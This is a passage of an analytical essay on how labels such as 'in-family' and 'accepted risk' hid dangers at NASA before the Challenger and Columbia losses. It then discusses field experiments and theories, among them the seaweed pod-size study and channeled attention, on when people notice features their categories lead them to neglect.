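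The leak test could also distort a comparison of cold and warm flights, because all four cold flights had the high-pressure test in their field joints and most of the early warm flights did not. Among the 15 flights that had it, all four cold ones suffered field-joint damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones is only about one in 90. One of the four had launched just 15 days before the telephone conference, and engineers may not have had its results. Without that flight, the chance is about one in 36.

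The data available that evening justified a strong suspicion about the cold, though they weren't enough to predict what would happen at 31°F, far below any temperature at which NASA had flown. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, engineers squeezed a ring and then pulled the metal away at about the speed of a real joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when they stopped the test. But one of the flights with soot past the rings had launched at 75°F, so anyone inclined to doubt the effect of cold had an example to cite.

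It is hard to say how much the labels contributed to the missing comparison. People often forget the cases where nothing happened, and the engineers who feared the cold did not make the full comparison either. But the labels did help keep their fear out of the top-level reviews, where somebody might have asked for that comparison.

### Foam as a maintenance job

The shuttle's large external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam, and pieces broke off and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. The specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that orbiters had returned with an average of 143 dents. NASA sorted such problems under several labels.

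| Label | What NASA meant by it | What people could then leave unasked |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | Someone must resolve it, or show it is no threat, before the next launch | Very little, if they applied it strictly |
| In-family | People have met the problem before, analysed it and understood it | How this case differs from earlier ones |
| Accepted risk | The threat is understood, can't be fully removed and is unlikely to recur | How to stop it |
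| Not a safety-of-flight issue | The threat is understood and does not endanger crew or vehicle | Whether the crew could die |
| Action | Someone must investigate and report by a set date | Whether to fly in the meantime |

The most dangerous foam came from the left *bipod ramp*, a thick wedge shaped by hand near the strut that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. In 1983 a piece 19 by 12 inches came off. NASA called it an in-flight anomaly and closed it once workers had repaired the orbiter. That made the orbiter fit to fly again, but the documents contain no record of anyone correcting the cause. After another loss in 1990, engineers drilled small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape. NASA was still studying the theory behind the holes when *Columbia* was lost.

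A third piece of foam, 26 by 10 inches, came off in 1992 and caused the largest area of tile damage up to then. One NASA office closed the problem as an "accepted risk" and another as "not a flight or safety issue". The labels contradict each other, since an accepted risk is still a threat to safety, but either one allowed the next launch. Over the years people used them almost interchangeably. By 1993 NASA was using the word "in-family" in its reasons for closing foam problems, and it increasingly treated foam damage as a "turnaround" matter, meaning work to do between flights.

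NASA had already seen that debris could cause serious damage. In 1988 a piece of a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off the shuttle *Atlantis*, and the heat of re-entry might have burned through if the tile had not happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. On the second day of that mission, mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm.

In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, another piece of bipod foam came off and hit a booster. Analysts who studied the launch film recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. Managers instead assigned an "action", with a report due after the next launch, and the due date later slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight. Managers did not have to discuss open actions at *Columbia*'s pre-launch review, and they did not discuss this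 one.

At the review for the flight in between, the argument on one slide was that the orbiter had suffered no safety-of-flight damage in 112 flights, including three with known bipod losses. The 112 is the wrong number to rely on, because only flights that lost a large piece can show whether such a loss is harmless. If one such loss in ten destroyed a shuttle, three in a row would still be harmless 73 per cent of the time. Even for all six losses that investigators now know of before *Columbia*'s, the chance that none destroyed a shuttle would be 53 per cent.

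### Who had a requirement for pictures?

*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of the left bipod ramp hit its left wing. Film analysts found the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. Their chairman asked a shuttle manager for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take. Four days later a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance asked how to get such pictures, and Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, asked for them by e-mail.

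On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the military's preparations to take pictures. She had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no, but she did not ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. The engineers took the cancellation as the answer to their own request and heard that they would need to show a "mandatory" need. Without the pictures, they couldn't prove the wing was damaged badly enough to make them mandatory. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but didn't send it.

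United Space Alliance first classed the strike as "out-of-family", and the procedures called for a formal "Tiger Team" with defined duties. The engineers formed a team, but nobody gave it that status, so no manager was responsible for directing it. People then compared the strike with the October strike. The pieces seemed similar in size, but the October piece had hit a booster and this one had hit a wing. Within days a safety manager had heard that the strike was "in-family", and NASA's most senior safety official left the decision about pictures to the shuttle managers.

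The team relied on a program called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The team estimated this piece at about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the program had overestimated the damage from small pieces. On 24 January a manager summarised their conclusions to Ham's team and mentioned that there was a lot of uncertainty. Ham asked whether it was "a turnaround issue only", and the manager said yes. The minutes leave out the foam strike.

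On 29 January a senior official at NASA headquarters discussed a new offer of military pictures. Because the managers had concluded that the strike was not a safety-of-flight issue, he would accept the pictures only if taking them interfered with nothing else. Nobody took any. The label "not a safety-of-flight issue" had become the reason for not getting the pictures that would have tested it.

### Schedule pressure, bad management or a settled habit

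Managers still knew that foam could kill. When Ham asked by e-mail whether NASA could say that lost foam never did serious damage, one manager answered "NO" and explained that it could lead to the loss of parts of the orbiter. Ham had also called the reasoning on the October slide "lousy". But years of calling foam a maintenance matter seem to have reversed the burden of proof. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

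Ham also thought that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. That belief would have given her little reason to want a picture of it, however the problem was labeled. At the board's request, NASA later studied two options that might have been tried, a rescue by *Atlantis* and a makeshift repair by the crew.

Schedule pressure is a strong rival explanation for the decision of October 2002. NASA had promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The next flight also had to bring home a station crew before it exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit. Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly could have delayed that flight, so managers had a reason to prefer assigning an action, which didn't delay it. But NASA set the 2004 date in 2001, so it can't explain why offices were calling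 foam an accepted risk in 1992. Other deadlines and tight budgets may have played a part then.

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission's case for blaming management over *Challenger*, which was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. The shrinking of the 18-page analysis supports this view, as does the launch constraint that never reached the top-level reviews. However, Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985, along with the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying. The commission itself found this history detailed enough to require action before the next flight, but headquarters did not ground the shuttle.

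Vaughan attributes the lost information to *structural secrecy*, her term for how layers and summaries in a large organisation keep people from seeing the whole problem even if nobody sets out to hide it. Accounts of the book differ on how much deadlines matter in her explanation. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), on the patient-safety website PSNet, stresses causes other than launch pressure, while Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure among the factors in normalization. The second reading fits the documents better. Deadlines gave people a reason to want an acceptable explanation, and they could draw one from earlier decisions to accept the problem.

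*Columbia* is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than its resemblance to *Challenger* suggests. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a 2006 NASA volume, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the *Columbia* report that presents history as a cause of the accident. The e-mails and slides are real, and anyone can check them, but the board did not reach its conclusion independently of Vaughan. Deciding between the explanations requires comparing cases in which one proposed cause differs and the others stay the same, and neither inquiry had such a comparison.

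### The hindsight objection

The warnings that are easy to pick out in hindsight were mixed in at the time with many others that came to nothing. Foam or other debris hit the orbiter on every flight, yet crews had come home from 111 of the 112 flights before *Columbia*'s last launch, all but *Challenger*'s last. Some kind of O-ring damage had shown up on more than half of the flights before that one, and all of them had landed safely. If NASA had stopped flying for every familiar anomaly, it would hardly have flown at all. Vaughan similarly argues that many of the signals looked weak or mixed to the people receiving them.

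The best reply is to check, without using the accidents as evidence, whether each problem met the definition of its label. "In-family" required NASA to understand the problem, but it could not explain why foam came off the left bipod ramp and had never been seen to come off the right. "Accepted risk" required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur, but foam loss appeared on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The O-ring that eroded by 0.171 inches had exceeded the limit on which managers had based their acceptance. Anyone at NASA could have made these checks before the accidents.

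Some people also predicted trouble. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that if a field joint failed in the same way as the nozzle joint, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Even this memo needs to be read with care, because investigators search for warnings that came true, and few people keep a list of those that didn't.

The worried engineers also wanted less than the objection implies. On those two occasions, Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather and Rocha's team wanted photographs; neither group asked NASA to ground the fleet. Even a small chance of serious damage justifies such modest precautions when a mistake could kill seven people.

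This evidence doesn't show how often a misapplied label led to harm, because the two inquiries followed the seals and the foam after each had destroyed a shuttle. An investigator could draw a random sample of other problems that NASA had closed as accepted risks and count how many met the definition of an accepted risk. If most of them didn't meet it and never hurt anyone, a misapplied label would be a reason to re-examine a problem, but would poorly predict which one would be fatal.

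## Testing whether the category caused the neglect

If somebody drew that random sample of closed NASA problems, they might find that managers often called a risk "accepted" when it didn't meet the definition. That would show that managers misused the label, but not that the label kept anyone from seeing a danger. The managers might have had no data, or they might have seen the danger clearly but had a launch date to meet.

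Investigators who know that something ended badly can easily skip the question of whether a category caused the neglect. *Executives' Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes how they reason backwards from the bad result to somebody's inaccurate perception. They can end up blaming a manager for failing to see a problem that the manager saw but had no money to fix.

### Four rival explanations

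The decision-maker may not have had the data. Starbuck and Milliken describe Facit, a company that made mechanical calculators. To find out how serious a threat electronic calculators were, its top managers told their salesmen to ask Facit's customers. The salesmen kept reporting that customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators, while the number of customers plummeted. The managers had noticed the new technology and asked about it, but the salesmen didn't ask people who had switched, because they were no longer customers. Thinking harder about electronic calculators wouldn't have helped the managers, but looking at their shrinking customer list might have.

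The decision-maker may also have noticed the feature and judged it unimportant. On the morning of *Challenger*'s launch, a crew inspecting the shuttle and launch pad for ice noticed very low temperatures on the boosters. The crew did not report the temperatures because its assignment was to look for ice.

Sometimes people are right to ignore something. In the late 1950s a division of the Koppers Company bought a computer system that produced weekly and monthly reports on its plants' stocks and output. Staff at headquarters hardly looked at the reports. The people who scheduled production couldn't wait for them, so they telephoned the plants every day. An investigator who found the reports unread might wrongly conclude that nobody was watching the stocks.

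Some people know about a feature and ignore it because acting on it would leave them worse off. This is hard to separate from inattention, because rewards also affect what people notice. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, reviews evidence that workers on piece rates are less likely to help their colleagues. It treats two explanations as plausible: the workers may have calculated that helping doesn't pay, or the pay scheme may have drawn their attention to their own output, so that they no longer notice when a colleague needs help. Removing the piece rate would be one way to tell these apart. Workers who were calculating should start helping again at once, while those who had stopped noticing might take longer.

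Finally, the decision-maker may have lacked the means to act, or believed so, as Linda Ham did about *Columbia*'s wing. Beliefs about means can also affect what people pay attention to. *Toward a theory of intraorganizational attention*, a study of managers in one firm facing a shock, found that those who thought the firm well able to cope paid more attention to opportunities and less to threats. If such a manager overlooks a threat, the cause may be confidence in the firm rather than the category they put the shock in.

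| Explanation | What the person can say about the feature | What should change their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The data were missing | Nothing, and nothing at hand would have told them | New data |
| They judged it unimportant | What it was, and why it didn't matter | Evidence that it matters |
| Acting was against their interest | What it was, though they may deny knowing | Different rewards |
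| They lacked the means | What it was, and why they couldn't act | Money, tools or authority |
| A category directed their attention elsewhere | Little or nothing, although the answer was at hand | Pointing to the feature or changing the category, with the same data, rewards and means |

People can judge a feature unimportant before or after looking at it. An engineer who compared valve prices and decided they don't matter can say roughly what a valve costs, but one who assumed this without looking can't. Only the second has neglected the price. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask people for the feature's value, such as the price, as well as whether they think it matters.

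Even good evidence of inattention doesn't show that a category caused it, because people also miss things when they are tired, busy or new to the job. Showing that the category was the cause requires a comparison between categories, which Whorf lacked and the triage study could only approximate.

### Farmers who didn't know the size of their pods

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) tested whether inattention or a lack of data explained what seaweed farmers missed. The farmers worked in Nusa Penida, a group of islands off Bali. They drive stakes into the shallow sea floor, string lines between them, and tie on *pods*, pieces of seaweed cut from the previous harvest. About five weeks later they harvest the crop, dry it and sell it. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average, so many had probably brought in more than a hundred harvests.

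The three economists started from a model in which a farmer can't track everything that might affect the crop, and so tracks only what seems likely to matter. Suppose that tracking pod size takes effort worth 5 a season, and that the farmer thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the right size would add 200 to the crop. The expected gain is 2, so the farmer sensibly ignores pod size. If the right size really would add 200, the farmer gives up 195 every season. This is an attentionally stable error, which further harvests don't correct because a farmer who doesn't know which pods were large can't see that they grew better.

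Many theories can explain why an experienced person still does a job badly. This one also predicts that the mistakes will be in the parts of the job that people can't describe when asked.

The researchers therefore began with a survey of 489 farmers, picked at random from a census of about 2,700. Of these, 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not even guess at the best size. Only 1 or 2 per cent could not give the length of their lines, the distance between lines, the best distance between pods or the best time to harvest. The researchers also measured the plots and found that pod size varied much more from farmer to farmer than the distances did.

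They then ran trials with 117 of the farmers, on the farmers' own plots. In one arm, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. In the other, 52 farmers planted pods of weights the researchers chose, such as 90, 120, 150 and 180 grams, spaced either 15 or 20 centimetres apart. Each farmer's trial had about 300 pods. The researchers weighed the seaweed twice while it was growing and again at harvest, and the farmers watched or helped throughout.

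Pod size mattered a good deal. In the sorting arm, the researchers estimated that a typical farmer could raise income by about 7 per cent by changing every pod from the farmer's average size to the best of the three sizes. The estimated gap in income between the worst and best sizes was about 23 per cent. In the arm with chosen weights, the estimated gain over the farmer's usual size was about 38 per cent. By contrast, 15 centimetres was the better spacing for 80 per cent of the farmers, and most were already using it. The income figures are calculated from the trial harvests and past prices, and the researchers did not measure what farmers earned afterwards.

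In the spring of 2008, after the trials, the researchers surveyed the 117 farmers again, along with about 115 others who had not taken part. They then gave each trial farmer a one-page table of results from the farmer's own plot and talked it through. The table highlighted the most profitable size and, for farmers who had tested spacing, also gave the best spacing. Two months later, the researchers surveyed everybody again.

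| Change since the first survey, compared with farmers who had no trial | After the trial | After the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reported changing a technique | +7 points | +16 points |
| Average pod size, as measured | −2 g | +7 g |
| Distance between pods, as measured (chosen-weights arm) | +0.3 cm | +0.2 cm |

None of the differences after the trial was large enough to rule out chance. After the summary, the 16-point difference in the share of farmers who reported changing something was large, since only 11 per cent of the other farmers did. The 7-gram difference in pod weight, on an average of about 100 grams, is less certain. It only just passes a lenient statistical test, and it fails that test when the analysis compares each farmer's pods only with that farmer's earlier pods.

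Pods had also shrunk in both groups since the first survey, so the 7 grams partly means that the trial farmers' pods shrank less. The clearest evidence comes from the few months between the last two surveys, when average pod size rose by nearly 7 grams among the trial farmers and fell by about 2 grams among the others. A gap that big would be very unlikely by chance.

An average in grams is also a crude measure of whether farmers followed the advice, because the advice differed between farmers. In the sorting arm, the summaries told about half the farmers that their largest pods did best and about 30 per cent that their smallest did. If everybody had followed the advice, some of the increases and decreases would have cancelled out.

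### What the seaweed design separates

The trial gave each farmer 300 weighed pods, but the farmers changed what they did only after somebody pointed out the relationship between size and yield in data they had already seen. This suggests that they hadn't simply lacked data. The sorting arm is especially useful because the researchers used only pods of the sizes that farmers were already cutting, so the plots had been producing much the same data every season.

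The distance between pods works as a check. The farmers already had opinions about it and were mostly getting it right, so the model predicts that a summary would not change the distance they used, and it didn't. But only the smaller arm tested distance, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Hanna and colleagues also considered whether careful cutting might take more effort than it is worth, but they argue that farmers who believed this would have had no reason to change after reading the summary. The variation was also large enough to notice. In the sorting arm, the weights of a farmer's pods typically spanned 39 grams, about a third of the average pod's weight, and people in laboratory tests can feel a weight difference of about 2 per cent.

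The design is less good at separating inattention from difficulty with arithmetic. By the end of the trial, the farmers had watched the researchers sort pods by size, so they must have known that somebody thought size was worth studying. But they still didn't know the average yield for each size, which is hard to work out in one's head from 300 pods. The researchers reply that 83 per cent of the farmers were literate and that they managed distance well. But distance is still visible on the line at harvest, whereas a farmer has to remember a pod's original size for five weeks. The survey is better evidence of inattention, because saying roughly how big a pod is takes no arithmetic.

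The farmers also knew the results were coming, so some may have waited for them. Every trial farmer received the summary. If the researchers had given it to only a random half, they could have ruled out that farmers were simply slow to act on the trial.

Missing data probably explains part of the loss too. The estimated gain was about 7 per cent when farmers chose among sizes they already used, but about 38 per cent when the researchers tried others. The two arms involved different farmers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some farmers would have done best with a size they had never planted. Those farmers couldn't have learned this from their own harvests, however closely they looked.

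The experiment also did not show that a category caused the neglect. Hanna and colleagues suggest that farmers may have learned from other crops that the spacing of seeds usually matters and their size usually doesn't. That would mean the farmers treated seaweed like any other crop, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

They offer a similar reading of an example from northern India, where tractors replaced bullocks. Although a foreign consultant had told farmers how to maintain the tractors, they didn't clean the air filters or replace the oil filters, and in cold weather they put blankets over the hoods, which can make an engine overheat. On this reading, the farmers looked after the tractors as they had looked after bullocks, which have no filters but need protection from the winter. If so, farmers who had never kept bullocks should learn to look after a tractor sooner, which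 somebody could check.

### Do managers see only their own department's problems?

In 1958 DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long case study about a steel firm and asked each to name the firm's most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the firm's organisation. Dearborn and Simon concluded that executives come to see the parts of a situation that relate to their own department's work.

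The design does a good job of ruling out self-interest as the explanation. The executives didn't work for the steel firm, so a sales manager gained nothing by calling its problem a sales problem. The instructor had also asked them to think like the head of the company. But the sample was tiny. If department had made no difference, there would still have been about a 1 in 29 chance that at least five of the six sales executives named sales.

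The bigger weakness is that the question asked executives for the most important problem. An executive who named sales may also have noticed the muddled organisation and ranked it second, which would be a difference in judgement rather than in what they saw. The executives had also chosen their careers, and people who tend to think about customers may be more likely to go into sales.

In 1988 James Walsh repeated the exercise with around 120 managers, who could list several problems, and found little sign that the managers were confined to the concerns of their own field. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies and concluded that the results differed because the procedures did. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more.

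Beyer and colleagues still found some effect of experience, but it was mostly that managers with experience in an area tended to mention certain problems less often, which they call "selective imperception". This fits the idea of neglect better than Dearborn and Simon's result does. However, the managers' beliefs, as the researchers measured them, did not explain the link between experience and perception. They should explain it if a career gives people a frame and the frame determines what they see.

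Evidence from managers' real work is also mixed. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that the field top executives had worked in did not affect which changes they perceived in their organisations' environments. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, surveyed top managers of large diversified companies and found no link between their careers and their beliefs about how to run such companies.

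Stimpert and Duhaime also describe two earlier studies with comparable samples of large companies. Both tested whether chief executives with a background in finance, accounting or law prefer to expand by buying other companies, while those from production or marketing prefer to build new businesses themselves. Only one of the studies found this pattern.

The tests support only a fairly modest claim. Executives who have to name one problem tend to name one from their own field, and experience may make them less likely to mention some others. A manager's department is therefore poor evidence that the manager was blind to anything. The wording of the question also matters. If the chair of a meeting asks each department head for the biggest problem, the answers may reflect the departments more than the company. The chair could ask each of them for five problems instead, with almost no extra effort.

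### Frames, skills and profits in companies

Companies are harder to test than individuals, because a company's history shapes its skills, customers and sources of profit as well as how it sees its market. If a camera maker is slow to sell digital cameras, its managers may not have understood them, but the company may also have lacked electronics engineers or had good reason to protect its film sales.

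Sarah Kaplan tried to separate these explanations in a 2008 study of 71 communications companies during the rise of fibre optics, which carry data as light through glass. Kaplan measured chief executives' attention to the technology by how much they wrote about it in their annual letters to shareholders, and the companies' response by their patents in it. Companies whose chief executives gave the technology more attention responded more strongly, even after Kaplan accounted for differences in the companies' capabilities and incentives. Attention could also partly make up for a company's poor starting position.

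Of the three company studies here, Kaplan's best separates the effect of a frame from that of capability, because it measures both in many companies. But it cannot show for certain whether attention came before the decision to invest. A chief executive who has already decided to invest will probably tell shareholders, perhaps before the first patent appears, and the letter is then a result of the decision rather than a cause. Managers' confidence in their company's abilities also affects what they attend to, so part of the effect of capability may show up as an effect of attention.

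Polaroid is a more detailed case, but it is only one case. In 2000, Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti published a history of the company's move into digital photography. By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42 per cent of its research budget on digital imaging, and by 1992 it had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera. It didn't put one on sale until 1996, when dozens of other companies were already in the market. Tripsas and Gavetti blame the delay on senior managers' belief that the company made its money from film and not from cameras, as a razor company makes its money from blades. A digital camera needs no film, so to these managers it did not look like a good business.

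The prototype rules out the simplest form of the capability explanation, since Polaroid's engineers could build the camera. But Polaroid may have lacked other capabilities, as it had little experience of making cheap electronics quickly or of selling them through the shops that stocked computers. Financial interest is also a serious alternative explanation. Film had a gross margin of around 70 per cent, which few makers of digital cameras could hope for. Managers who protected that margin may have understood the new technology but misjudged how long film would last.

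Polaroid's managers noticed digital photography. If their frame hid anything, it was the possibility of making money from selling cameras alone. The best evidence would be documents showing whether they ever estimated what such a business could earn. Never making an estimate because they saw cameras only as a way to sell film would be much closer to neglect than making one and judging the business unattractive.

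In a 2012 study, Mary Benner and Tripsas examined which features companies from three older industries introduced in digital cameras between 1991 and 2006. Photography companies tended to treat the digital camera as a replacement for a film camera, where an optical zoom makes sense. Consumer electronics companies tended to treat it as part of a home video system, where video clips make sense, and computer companies as a computer accessory, where use as a webcam does. Benner and Tripsas found that companies from the same industry tended to introduce the same features at about the same time. Companies also copied others from their former industry, and that industry's influence faded as they gained experience with a feature.

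This pattern fits the idea that each company sorted the camera into a category it already knew. But a company's old industry also determines its skills. A photography company knows how to make lenses, so it might offer an optical zoom early because it could do so cheaply. That advantage would also fade as other companies learned. The copying is somewhat better evidence for a frame, because every company could see all its rivals' cameras in shops but copied those from its own industry. Still, a rival with similar skills is also the easiest to copy.

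A sharper test would use features that cost every company nearly the same to add. If a photography company's camera already had the parts to work as a webcam and needed only a little software, lack of skill would be a poor explanation for leaving the function out. The company might still have asked its customers and found that they didn't want it, so an investigator would also need to know whether it had asked.

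### Observations that count for and against

These observations support a claim that a category caused the neglect:

- The person can't say what the feature's value was, although it was in front of them, but can answer similar questions about other features.
- More data made no difference, but pointing to the feature in the old data did.
- People with the same data, rewards and means treat the feature differently when somebody gives them a different category, preferably at random.
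- People who never learned the category, such as newcomers from another trade, notice the feature sooner.
- The neglect continues for a while after the reward for it has gone.

These observations undermine it:

- Notes, e-mails or an interview show that the person knew about the feature and gave a reason for setting it aside.
- The person looked for the feature, but the data were missing or wrong.
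- The person ignored one record of the feature because they had a better source.
- Behaviour changed as soon as the rewards or the budget changed, without anybody mentioning the feature.
- People who used a different category, or none, missed the feature just as often.

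## Conditions under which a neglected feature gets noticed

The seaweed farmers didn't learn from years of experience that pod size mattered, but people sometimes notice a neglected feature on their own. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) gives a mathematical theory of when this happens.

The theory grew out of the idea behind the seaweed study, that people track only what they believe will matter. Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014) had modelled this for someone who is learning to make forecasts and can't later recall what they didn't record. In the newer theory, people's beliefs also affect how they define what they do track. For example, a manager who wonders whether rude employees are less productive first has to decide which conversations count as rude.

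### The patient who counts only treated colds

The main example in the newer theory is a patient who often takes a cold medicine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that her colds clear up quickly 60 per cent of the time whether or not she takes the medicine. She is sure that they clear up quickly 30 per cent of the time without it, but she doesn't know how often they do with it. A quick recovery is worth £20 to her, and the medicine costs £5.

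She thinks she only needs to know how often treated colds clear up quickly, so she counts only treated colds. Of the first 50, 30 clear up quickly. She puts the rate at 60 per cent and credits the medicine with the extra 30 points. That makes it worth £6 a cold to her, so she keeps paying £5 for it, although it has no effect.

Counting more treated colds won't correct her belief, because about 60 per cent of them will keep clearing up quickly, as she now expects. The evidence against her belief is in the untreated colds, which the theory assumes she can also observe, through an acquaintance who always makes the opposite choice. If 30 of the acquaintance's 50 untreated colds clear up quickly, that result is nearly 15,000 times as likely if the true rate is 60 per cent as if it is 30 per cent. But she doesn't count the untreated colds, because she thinks she already knows how often they clear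 up quickly.

Now suppose that she is wrong but unsure, and thinks the figure without medicine is either 20 or 40 per cent. The medicine would be worth £8 a cold if the figure were 20 per cent and £4 if it were 40, so she needs to know which is right before she buys it. She counts the untreated colds and gets 60 per cent, which shows her that both guesses were wrong and that the medicine adds nothing. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this *incidental learning* because she found her mistake while collecting data to answer a different question.

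The theory compares how probable a person's observations are under their own belief and under an alternative they might consider. If the ratio of the first probability to the second approaches zero as observations accumulate, the person eventually gives up the belief. An unlikely observation isn't enough on its own. Any particular jumbled sequence of 200 coin tosses is extremely unlikely, and nobody doubts a coin for producing one. Two hundred heads in a row is just as unlikely from a fair coin, but it is far more likely from one biased towards heads, and people know that coins can be biased.

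An error is *attentionally stable* if a person never discovers it from the observations they bother to make, although they would if they attended to everything. The economists usually assume that the person compares their belief with the true explanation. This makes discovery easier than it often is in life, where the right explanation may not occur to anybody.

Ignoring one set of cases can also distort a person's beliefs about the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018) imagine a useless treatment for an illness from which half of all patients recover quickly. An observer is sure that nobody recovers quickly without treatment. Half of the patients are treated, but the observer learns whether a patient was treated in only half of the cases. When a patient whose treatment status is unknown recovers quickly, the observer attributes the recovery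 to the treatment, and so comes to believe that two thirds of treated patients recover quickly.

### Doing better with less information

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether people who are unsure learn more than others from the same results. In each round, a computer picked one of 100 projects, 15 of which were successes, and ran a test that was right 80 per cent of the time. The 128 students estimated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative. The right answer for a positive test was 41 per cent.

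The researchers gave half the students both figures and the other half neither. All of them then faced the same problem for 200 rounds. After each round they saw whether the project had succeeded, and a list of earlier results stayed on the screen.

More than half of the informed students began by answering 80 per cent after a positive test and 20 per cent after a negative one. They used the accuracy of the test and ignored how few projects succeeded, as many people did with the taxi witness. The table shows the average answers for a positive test, including those from later versions of the experiment.

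| | Knew the figures | Did not know them |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 64% | 60% |
| After 200 rounds | 54% | 46% |
| After 200 rounds, with a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% | not tried |
| After 200 rounds, with the results added up in a table | 44% | 41% |

The uninformed students ended up closer to the truth, although the informed students could in principle have worked out the exact answer in the first round. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the informed students who had begun with the 80 and 20 answers. In the version where the computer told people that their first answers were wrong, those who had made this mistake learned about as well as everyone else, so they weren't simply bad at learning.

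Another version let participants lock in their answers, which the computer then repeated for all remaining rounds. Locking in didn't let anyone leave early. About half of the informed participants had locked in by round 20, compared with 6 per cent of the uninformed. Locking in early isn't necessarily a sign of error, because some informed participants may have combined the figures and the results sensibly. But those who began with the 80 and 20 answers also locked in early, and they still had a lot to learn.

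A second task gave similar results. Participants voted between a sure $6 and a gamble that paid $10 or nothing. The gamble went ahead only if a computer also voted for it, and the computer did so only when the gamble would pay $10. Voting for the gamble therefore always paid $6 or $10, but many people saw a choice between playing safe and taking a risk. After 99 rounds with feedback, 57 per cent of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for the gamble, compared with 75 per cent of those who had to learn them from the feedback.

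The researchers then described the same options in a more complicated way. Informed participants became less confident, and 70 per cent of them ended up voting for the gamble, close to the 73 per cent of uninformed participants. This fits another conclusion of the theory, that people can persistently get a simple problem wrong but get a harder one right, because the harder one makes them look at the results.

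These experiments are the best evidence for the link between being unsure and noticing. They don't match the theory exactly, since many informed students moved only part of the way from their first answer to the right one. Some also resisted obvious evidence. When a table on the screen gave them the success rate, 8 per cent of informed participants still gave the 80 and 20 answers in both the first round and the last.

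### Why broad categories outlast narrow ones

Suppose a clinic treats all sore throats as one category, although antibiotics help only some of them. The doctors see no reason to count recoveries by cause, so their counts won't show the difference. Another doctor wrongly believes that antibiotics work better in patients with blood group A, but isn't sure how much better. To find out, this doctor has to count recoveries by blood group, and after enough patients the recovery rates turn out to be the same.

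Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues explain the difference by how certain people are about a feature's effect. Someone who thinks a feature matters is often unsure how much, so they have a reason to look, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter is certain that its effect is zero and has no such reason. The theory therefore predicts that people will tend to keep categories that leave out a real difference, and will tend to discover when their categories include a false one.

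A big error can be harder to discover than a small one. An employee who is certain that she always submits her travel receipts never checks whether she did. If she knew that she sometimes forgot, she would put the receipts on a to-do list, and might be shocked to find them still on it a year later.

Nobody seems to have tested the prediction about broad and narrow categories directly. The seaweed farmers fit it, because they ignored pod size and got distance about right, but they are only one case. Astrology looks like a counterexample, because it sorts people into twelve groups that predict nothing and has lasted for more than two thousand years. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that believers may read their horoscope every day without noticing that it doesn't match events. Over-narrow categories are likely to fail only if the person using them is unsure how much they matter and has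 to make decisions that depend on the answer.

That condition may often be missing in an organisation. A technician who has to choose among six codes for a broken fan, when two would do, may never see figures showing that the extra codes make no difference, and the person who sees the figures may have no reason to ask whether the extra codes are needed.

### Expensive mistakes

In the theory, people choose what to watch based on how useful they think it is, so larger consequences don't make them notice a mistake sooner unless those consequences show up in something they already watch.

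Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues illustrate this with a bagel seller. Suppose a bagel costs 40 cents to make, and the seller charges $1, sells 100 a day and makes $60. At $1.50 he would sell 90 and make $99, but he believes he would sell only 50 and make $55, so he keeps the lower price. The mistake costs him $39 a day, but his accounts show exactly the $60 he expects.

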